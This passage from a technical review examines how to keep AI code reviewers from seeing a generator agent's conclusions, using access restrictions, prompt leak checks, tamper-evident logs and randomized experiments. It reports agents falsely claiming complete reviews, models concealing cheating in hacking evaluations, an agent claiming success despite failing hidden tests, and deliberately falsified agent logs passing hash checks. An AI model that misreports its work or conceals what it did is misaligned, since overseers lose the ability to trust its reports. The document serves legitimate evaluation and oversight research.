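- **Container:** the official tests and solutions stay on the host machine and never enter the container.
- **Scoring:** the system bypasses the official scoring program while the agent is developing its skills.
- **Prompt:** the verifier's instructions tell it to use only the task and the environment files.

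In describing the scoring level, Yan and colleagues write that the official scoring never runs during this phase. This seems to conflict with their statement that the system uses a single pass/fail bit from the official tests when it calls the verifier again to write deeper tests. The bit reveals nothing about the tests' content, but it does show whether the work passed, so the verifier isn't blind if it sees the bit or can infer it from being called again.

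The researchers then searched the logs of the runs and found no reference to the official test files in the agents' actions. This is good evidence that the agents didn't access those files. The search didn't cover the agent's own scripts and notes, so it isn't evidence of whether the verifier read them.

Isolation also didn't make the verifier accurate. On 84 tasks, it approved 25 of the 43 pieces of work that failed the official tests, a miss rate of 58%. (The official tests were strict, and 12 of those 25 had passed most of them.)

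In a test on social-reasoning tasks, adding the verifier raised the agent's score from 74.5% to 80.8%. The researchers did not compare it with a verifier that could read the agent's reasoning, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from isolating the verifier.

### Searching the prompt for leaked text

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, study AI systems that write a doctor's notes from the transcript of a consultation, and LLM judges that compare the notes with the transcript. In their pipeline, one model call lists the medical facts in the transcript, a second removes unsuitable facts, and a third checks whether the note contains each remaining fact. If the first two calls saw the note, the list might simply follow it, so a program confirms that they haven't seen it.

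The functions that build the prompts for these steps receive only the transcript and, for the second step, the list. Before each call, the program also takes three 120-character passages from every note about that consultation, from the beginning, middle and end. If any of them appears in the prompt, ignoring spacing and capitalization, the program stops with an error. All 74 calls in the main test ran to completion, so the check never found a leak.

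The check takes little effort to run and a team could easily copy it, but it catches only long verbatim passages. The last line of the invented note, "Root cause found, all tests pass.", has 33 characters, so if only that line leaked into a prompt, no 120-character passage would match. A paraphrase would also get through. Checking for much shorter passages would raise false alarms, since the notes and the code both contain names like `charge_customer`.

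It also covers only the prompt, which is enough for a model without tools. A reviewer with file access gets most of its text from tool calls, so the program would have to search the exported folder before the review and every tool result during it.

Fox and colleagues give a separate reason to control the reading order, even among permitted files. They tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes, one intact and one with an error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing (guessing would give 50%). On single notes, the best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the intact ones. The pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the intact ones. The researchers attribute about a third of the improvement to having a list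 of facts and the rest to judging each fact separately.

The flaw in the double-payment fix is also an omission, since the code doesn't handle two servers processing the same order. A reviewer that reads the new code first may miss this because the check for earlier payments looks sensible. If it first uses the specification to list the ways a customer could pay twice, it may think of this case and then check the code for it.

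### Fixed packets of evidence

Another way to restrict a reviewer is to give it a packet containing everything it may use. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that test a website for security flaws while some of the site's responses are deceptive. AI judges then assessed whether the evidence in the record supported each agent's final report. Each judge's packet was a read-only folder containing the scoring rules, the evidence and the required output format. The packet hid which model had done the work and whether the site had been deceptive. The judges had no web access and kept no memory between sessions.

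The packets include the agent's report because the judges have to assess it, but under the rules, a sentence in the report proves only that the agent wrote it. A claim counts as supported only if something outside the report, such as a recorded response from the site, confirms it. A reviewer could apply the same rule to NOTES.md after its release.

A second model checks a judge's reasoning. It receives the judge's claim and the passages cited for it, but not the judge's score. The system also freezes the reviews before an adjudicator reads them. Some limits are instructions rather than technical restrictions, such as the line in the judge's prompt that bans looking in parent folders.

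Two judges separately assessed each of the 450 reports and agreed on 416. That agreement is high, but both judges were the same model, GLM-5.2, and would tend to make the same mistakes. A human expert then audited all 450 final records and, like the judges, did not know which model had written each report. But the expert was auditing the judges' labels and so presumably saw each one before forming an opinion, the same arrangement that made verification at the FBI's laboratory hard to trust.

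In *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long-term personal assistants, two AI reviewers in separate contexts read records with the agents' identities removed. The records keep the text that the agents wrote, which may include descriptions of their results, so the reviewers may still see what the agents concluded. An agent can't get credit just for saying that it delivered something, because the rules require an action that the outside system accepted.

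For *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of software that calls language models, human reviewers had to judge what a piece of software should do without seeing what it actually did. They worked in separate batches that gave them access only to the specification and the expected behavior, and an audit of every batch found no access to the source code. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that damage correct work when falsely accused, uses a simpler check. A fresh Claude Code session receives only two test tasks and the review criteria, and repeats the checks two people have made.

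### Passing structured objects between roles

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a review among six roles, each played by a language model in its own session. The roles exchange only data in a fixed format. An ordinary program checks the format, passes the data on and computes the verdict, so no model can approve the work by declaring it correct.

Each role sees only part of the case. One extracts the claims from the generator's record before anyone has run a check, so the results can't influence which claims the system examines. Another works out the requirements for the finished task from the task itself and some information about the starting state, without seeing the generator's account or files. This is meant to stop the generator from narrowing the goal to something like "the provided tests pass", which is the paper's example. In the double-payment task,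 that role would start from the rule that no customer pays twice.

The system also distinguishes evidence in the generator's record from evidence in the finished files. The record alone isn't enough to decide whether a requirement about the files has been met. For example, a logged test pass wouldn't establish that the payment code works.

In the reported experiments, though, part of this separation depended on the roles following instructions. The system can run on two platforms, one of which gives each role only its permitted tools. Sun and colleagues used the other, which states the tool limits in the prompt, although it did put the roles that collect evidence in a sandbox without network access. They acknowledge this difference between the platforms.

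The system had to pick a successful attempt from five at each of 89 command-line tasks. It did so for 80 tasks, compared with 74 for a method in which the same model scored written records of the attempts. The two methods differ in many ways, including whether the reviewer can run checks, so the result doesn't show that separating the roles caused the gain. The paper lists tests of individual components as future work.

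The error analysis shows a form of contamination that hiding verdicts doesn't prevent. In one task, the generator had to rank documents by similarity to a query and report the fifth, but it got the ranking wrong. The verifier treated the generator's recorded ranking as correct, although nobody had told it that the answer was right. It found that the answer matched the ranking and gave the work a score of 0.9998.

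A stronger model in the same roles avoided this mistake by asserting only what the record showed, and gave a partial verdict. But both models approved a database repair after checking it against the database the generator had repaired. So for the double-payment fix, exporting the generator's raw output isn't entirely safe either. The reviewer should use the output to learn how to reproduce the bug, then run the program itself.

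### Enforcement by access rights

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) makes the general case for building access restrictions into an AI agent's tools instead of asking the agent to respect them. Human institutions don't assume that every employee is reliable, so they separate duties and restrict information, but they still depend on people to follow the rules. A peer reviewer who has been asked not to look up an anonymous author, for example, can still do so. An AI agent without a function for retrieving a document can't retrieve it, whatever its instructions.

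Waites's example is a system for writing documents. A Composer writes a draft from source materials, a Corroborator compares the draft with the sources, and a Critic judges the argument without access to the sources or to the function that lists them. Waites wants the Critic to judge whether the text itself makes its case, without the existence of evidence elsewhere affecting that judgment.

The paper is less clear about whether the Critic can see earlier verdicts. One part gives the Critic a function for listing feedback documents, which include past reports by the Corroborator and the Critic, but elsewhere Waites says that it sees only the draft and the specifications. The Critic can also infer that the Corroborator has approved the facts, because it receives a draft only after that approval. Fingerprint verifiers who receive only identifications can likewise infer the first examiner's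 conclusion.

Waites reports that the system completed 69% of 474 writing projects, at an average cost of $0.29 per completed project. The Corroborator flagged 52% of 733 documents as containing at least one unsupported claim. In 98 projects with complete review cycles, the score the Critic gave rose by an average of 25 points out of 100 from the first draft to the last.

None of this shows that restricting access improved the reviews. A coin toss would also produce the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents, which Waites argues indicates real quality control. The scores rise partly by design, because the Composer revises each draft using the Critic's comments until the Critic gives it at least 85 points. The study had no control group, and the system wrote the paper about itself under human direction. Waites calls the results observations that motivate an experiment, and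 proposes comparing this system with a single agent and with a version that restricts what the agents read only through instructions.

All of these designs need the second of those comparisons. Yan and colleagues' log search, Fox and colleagues' prompt check and the audit of the code-blind batches each show that a barrier held. Chen and colleagues measured how often separated judges agree, and Sun and colleagues measured how well a whole system performs. None of these studies compared the same reviewer's verdicts with and without the barrier. The closest comparisons are Liu and Gao's test, in which committing to a verdict before seeing the notes helped only slightly, and the *cross-agent-review* test, in which redaction didn't help either model catch more bugs.

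Access rights are also easier to enforce for a Critic that only reads documents than for a code reviewer. A code reviewer needs to run programs, and a general command line can open any file in the container. The reviewer's access depends on which files are in the container, so the export list matters more than the list of permitted tools.

### What the reviewer loses

A reviewer that can't see the generator's account has to repeat some of its work. In Sun and colleagues' system, generating one attempt at a task took about 3 minutes and cost $0.02, while checking it took tens of minutes. An agent took about ten times as long when the verifier accompanied it as it worked. Much of this extra time comes from the number of roles and checks, so a single blinded reviewer would add far less. But it would still have to reproduce the bug and write its own tests, including some that the generator had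 already written.

Missing context can also cause wrong rejections. One of the command-line tasks named three programming libraries that a solution could use. The verifier rejected a correct solution because it also imported `sys`, a standard part of the Python language. The role that sets the requirements never sees the solution or the generator's explanation, so it had only the literal text to go on. (The generator's explanation might not have helped, of course, if it didn't mention the import.)

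Practical knowledge also gets lost. In five of Yan and colleagues' 84 tasks, the verifier couldn't generate or run its tests properly and rejected correct work. Most of these tasks were unusual, such as repairing a build system or using a proof assistant. Notes on how to run the project might have prevented some of these failures, and they belong on the export list because they contain no judgment of whether the work is correct.

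Finally, a permanent quarantine keeps the reviewer from seeing notes that would have corrected it. Some notes identify a doubtful point. If the generator had written "I did not test this with several servers" in NOTES.md, a permanently blinded reviewer would never see the most useful line in the file. Other notes make a specific claim that the reviewer can test and refute, like the one about custom conversion rules that Luo and colleagues describe. Sequencing keeps these benefits because the reviewer gets the notes after its first verdict.

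## Recording what the reviewer opened, and measuring the effect

An export list can let a prior conclusion through, and most reviewers work without such a list. Either way, a team that records everything the reviewer reads can check afterwards whether the reviewer saw a prior conclusion. These records could also supply the missing value of *e*, the share of reviews with exposure.

### What an access record contains

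An *access record* lists, in order, all the text that entered the reviewer's context. For each file read and each search result, it holds the time, the text the tool returned, and a hash of that text (a short fingerprint, like the one Dong and Chen published for their answer key). The hash lets a program check which version of NOTES.md the reviewer saw, since the file may have changed later. The record also marks where the reviewer first states a verdict.

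The record has to include the exact prompt and every file that the prompt names. Dong's prompt contained no figures, but two of the files it listed did. The record also has to include text the user didn't type, because Codex and Claude Code add their own system instructions, as Song points out, and files such as CLAUDE.md load automatically.

Here is an invented record of a review of the double-payment fix:

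| Time | Event | Text that reached the reviewer | Hash | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Full prompt | Task, specification, project rules | a41f… | No exposure |
| 09:00:15 | Glob `*.md` | `README.md`, `NOTES.md` | 09be… | No exposure |
| 09:00:41 | Read `src/payments.py` | Source code | c7d2… | No exposure |
| 09:01:10 | `grep -rn -A 1 "charge_customer" .` | 18 lines, including "Root cause found, all tests pass." | 5e90… | Exposure before the verdict |
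| 09:03:27 | Run the tests | "142 passed" | f318… | No exposure |
| 09:04:50 | First verdict | "The fix works." | 2b6c… | – |
| 09:05:12 | Read `NOTES.md` | The whole note | d8a5… | Exposure after the verdict |

The option `-A 1` makes grep print one extra line after each match. The fourth line of the note mentions `charge_customer`, so the grep search also returned the fifth line, which contains the conclusion. A list of opened files would show that the reviewer opened NOTES.md only after its verdict, and the review would wrongly pass as blinded. Relying on file names in search results could cause the opposite error, because the Glob search returned the name NOTES.md but none of its text.

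Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, use a rule that avoids both mistakes. They asked agents to review collections of files, and counted a file as touched only if a tool's output included a line found in that file and nowhere else in the collection. They counted a planted defect as read only if every line needed to identify it had appeared. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects they had read by this rule and 1.8% of the others, so the measure does track the evidence an agent had seen.

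A team could search every tool result for the lines of NOTES.md that state a conclusion, however short. Like the prompt check by Fox and colleagues, this search would miss paraphrases. Paraphrases are likely if the reviewer delegates reading to subagents, which work in their own contexts and report back. Smyth and colleagues had to collect the subagents' records separately because each agent program stores them differently.

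The record shows when the reviewer stated a verdict, not when it made up its mind. If nobody asks for a verdict until the end, everything the reviewer read counts as exposure before the verdict.

### Who writes the record

Normally the program that runs the agent also writes the log. *Hearsay*, by Dai and colleagues, audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting that program. One widely used program, SWE-agent, saved incomplete records on 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model requested several tool calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. A rejected call returns no text, so this gap wouldn't hide an exposure, but the record didn't show that anything was missing.

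Hashes can't show that a record is complete and accurate if the program that writes the record also computes the hashes. Dai and colleagues made one program omit or invent messages in its own record on 28 runs, and its hash chain passed the check every time.

They keep a second record, which they call a ledger, outside the program's control. A proxy between the program and the model logs every request and reply, and another process logs the commands started and the files changed. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, and a public service timestamps the latest. Comparing this ledger with the program's own records, using rules fixed in advance, exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The runs lasted at most seven minutes each, so longer reviews remain untested.

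The proxy is well suited to detecting exposure, because a note can influence the model only if its text is in a request. Dai and colleagues mention that the proxy misses the last tool result of a run, because the program never sends it back to the model. That doesn't matter here, since the model never sees that result either.

### Why the reviewer's own account isn't enough

Asking the reviewer whether it had read any earlier conclusions would be simpler, but its answer may be unreliable. The three models in *Hearsay* overstated the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's word by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted did not appear in the material.

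Before repeating the test on runs by another company's model, Dai and colleagues predicted that the examiner with the 18-point gap would again overstate its share by at least 10 points. It overstated its share by 30 points, and the other examiner they tested did so by 47. These examiners were classifying passages, which is a different task from listing what they had read.

Smyth and colleagues tested the second task more directly. Twelve models had to review every file in a collection and report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The scenarios were deliberately demanding, so the rates may be lower in everyday work.

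Those agents overstated what they had read. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports something closer to a reviewer concealing an exposure. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious during hacking tasks, the models did not consistently acknowledge their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. A reviewer that nobody has told to avoid NOTES.md may not treat reading it as worth mentioning.

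### Screening many records

Reading thousands of records by hand is impractical, so evaluators use models to search them. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes the tool that CAISI used to find leaked answers. The tool gives three models the full transcript, including tool results, along with a list of known ways to cheat, with examples, and information about the intended solution. Each model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reports detections with an average confidence of at least 5 and had people check every case of successful cheating that it published.

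CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers that flag, for example, every internet search. People can discard false alarms, but they are unlikely to find a case the tool never flagged. CAISI also stored the human labels to test later versions of the tool against them. The models became much more reliable when given the intended solution, which suggests that a tool screening for exposure should have the text of NOTES.md.

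Checking only the flagged cases can't show how many the tool missed. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends also checking a sample of the transcripts that the tool did not flag, ideally with people who can't see the tool's output.

This gives a way to estimate *e*. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 reviews and people confirm exposure in 90 of them. They also read 100 of the 900 unflagged reviews and find two more exposures. That suggests the tool missed about 18 cases in total, so *e* is about 11%. But the 2% exposure rate among unflagged reviews is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 7%, so *e* could be anywhere from 9% to 15%.

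A simpler screen searches for file paths. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested how a file of project rules affects four coding agents, using hidden tests to score their work. Dhuri searched every transcript and code change for the paths of the hidden files. The search flagged 6 of 807 step records, but no agent had read a hidden file in any of those six. Three hits came from a test that an agent had itself named `test_step3`. In the other three, an agent had listed the running processes, and the list included command lines from the experiment.

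The agents had no permission to read the hidden files, so the zero mainly confirms that the barrier worked. We can infer little from it about how often a reviewer opens notes it is allowed to read. A path search would also miss text copied to another file.

### Why comparing exposed and unexposed reviews misleads

With good records, a team could compare the verdicts of reviewers that saw the note with those of reviewers that didn't, but the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose the note has no effect, and reviewers examine 1,000 wrong fixes, half easy to judge and half hard (invented numbers). On the easy fixes, they come across the note in 20% of reviews and miss 10% of the errors. The hard fixes require more searching, so they come across the note in 60% of reviews, and they miss 40% of the errors.

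The exposed group then has 100 easy and 300 hard cases, with 130 missed errors (32.5%). The unexposed group has 400 easy and 200 hard cases, with 120 missed errors (20%). The note seems to raise the miss rate by 12.5 points, although it had no effect.

The bias can also go the other way if thorough reviewers find both the note and the bug. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, longer reviews were associated with either more or fewer harmful flips, depending on the model. Comparing only reviews of equal length wouldn't fix this, because the note can itself change how long a reviewer investigates, as it did with the invented employee table.

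### Placing the note at random

Random assignment avoids the problem. Before each review, a program gives the generator's conclusions a 50% chance of being included in the reviewer's container. The two groups then have similar proportions of easy and hard fixes, and of careful and careless reviews.

Both groups should get the steps for reproducing the bug and the raw output, since otherwise the experiment measures the effect of losing evidence as well as the conclusion. Neither group must have access to other copies of the conclusion, such as the commit message. Some of the fixes should be correct, to test whether the note also reduces false alarms.

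The analysis has to compare the groups as the coin assigned them, including the reviewers that had the note available and never opened it. Leaving those out would bring back the original bias. The access record is still useful, because it gives the share of reviewers that saw the conclusion. Suppose that reviewers miss 30% of errors without the note and 37% with it available, and that half of the second group saw it. If the note has no effect on reviewers that don't see it, the whole difference of 7 points comes from that half, so seeing the note raised their miss rate by 14 points. If reviewers that find the note would otherwise also have missed 30% of errors, they would have rejected 70% of the wrong fixes, and *f* is 14/70, or 20%. (This is a net figure, since a note may also help some reviewers find an error.)

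Dhuri's study shows how the assignment can fail. Dhuri wanted to know whether the rules file changed the agents' behavior when nothing blocked forbidden requests. But in three of the four test settings, an error in the run script meant that a filter blocked such requests in every run with the rules file and every run with no file, so the question went unanswered. Some agents also learned from the process lists that the filter was on. A team should therefore record what each container actually held, and keep the assignment out of anything the reviewer can read.

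### How many reviews it takes

Suppose a team wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% *power*). The usual formula for the number of reviews in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p is their average. With 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, the bracket comes to about 1.41. Its square, 1.99, divided by 0.01 gives 199 reviews per group, or 398 in total.

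That number assumes that every reviewer in the note group reads the note. If only some do, the difference between the groups shrinks and the required number grows quickly:

| Share that reads the note | Error rates to tell apart | Reviews per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 50% | 10% and 15% | 686 |
| 5% | 10% and 10.5% | about 57,800 |

When reviewers rarely open notes, it takes much less work to estimate *e* and *f* separately. The team can estimate *e* from the access records of ordinary reviews, and measure *f* in an experiment that puts the note in the prompt of every reviewer in one group. The experiment is somewhat less realistic, because a note in the prompt may influence a reviewer more than one that turns up in a search.

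Even 199 may be far too few to detect the effect of an ordinary note. The *Frozen Judges* experiment found that agents' closing messages raised the acceptance of failed fixes by at most a few percentage points. Distinguishing a miss rate of 30% from one of 33% takes about 3,760 reviews per group.

### Why repeated runs don't count separately

The formula also requires the reviews to be independent, so a team can't reach 199 by reviewing ten fixes twenty times each. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026), eighteen model configurations each judged eight research packages with a planted fault and eight clean counterparts, for a total of 288 judgments. Waks and Glocker stress that these are repeated evaluations of eight pairs, not 288 independent examples.

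Nearly every model flagged the same six faults, with 16 to 18 detections each. The other two faults were omissions. Two models flagged one of them, and one model flagged the other. Overall, the models flagged 104 of 144 faulty packages, or 72%. If four of the eight faults had been omissions, the rate would have been about 51%. Adding more models would not have revealed that the rate depends on which faults were chosen.

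A common correction divides the number of judgments by 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where k is the number of judgments per item and ρ measures how strongly judgments of the same item agree (0 for not at all, 1 for completely). Here, k is 18 and ρ is roughly 0.7, so the 144 judgments provide about as much information as 11 independent ones.

Different items can also depend on each other. In 11 of 36 steps with the rules file, one of Dhuri's agents reported success even though its code failed most of the hidden tests. Those 11 steps came from only four projects, because each later step built on the code from the first.

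Repeated runs still help reduce chance variation. Song reviewed each of his 30 items up to three times per condition, averaged the runs for each item, and based his tests on 30 pairs of averages instead of 90 sessions. A team could likewise have each fix reviewed with and without the note, in separate sessions, and compare the two results. This cancels out differences in difficulty between fixes, so it usually takes fewer fixes than comparing two separate groups.

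### What to do with a contaminated verdict

If the record shows that the reviewer saw the note before giving its verdict, the best option for a decision that matters is to rerun the review in a new session that can't reach the note. The team should keep both verdicts and apply the same rule to every exposed review. Rerunning only the rejections would give wrong fixes a second chance to pass, so a reviewer that misses 30% of wrong fixes would let through 51% of them (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30).

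If a rerun costs too much, the team can keep the verdict and label it as exposed to the earlier agent's conclusions. Any bug the reviewer reported may still be real, and anyone can check by running the code, but the reviewer's approval shouldn't count as a second opinion.

CAISI suggests discarding contaminated runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. Marking them as failures makes sense for an agent that broke the rules of a test, but a reviewer that opened a permitted file hasn't broken any rules. Discarding them can distort the statistics. In the invented example with easy and hard fixes, reviewers missed 25% of all errors, but only 20% in the reviews that remain after discarding the exposed ones, because the remaining reviews were mostly of easy fixes. In an experiment with random assignment, discarding exposed reviews would also undo the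 randomization.

Any exclusion can change the result, so it helps to report the figures with and without the excluded sessions, as Song did for 14 review sessions that had crashed or returned unreadable output. Withholding the original request raised the weakest reviewer's F1 score by 3.0 points when he left those sessions out, and by 0.9 points when he counted them as reviews that had found nothing.
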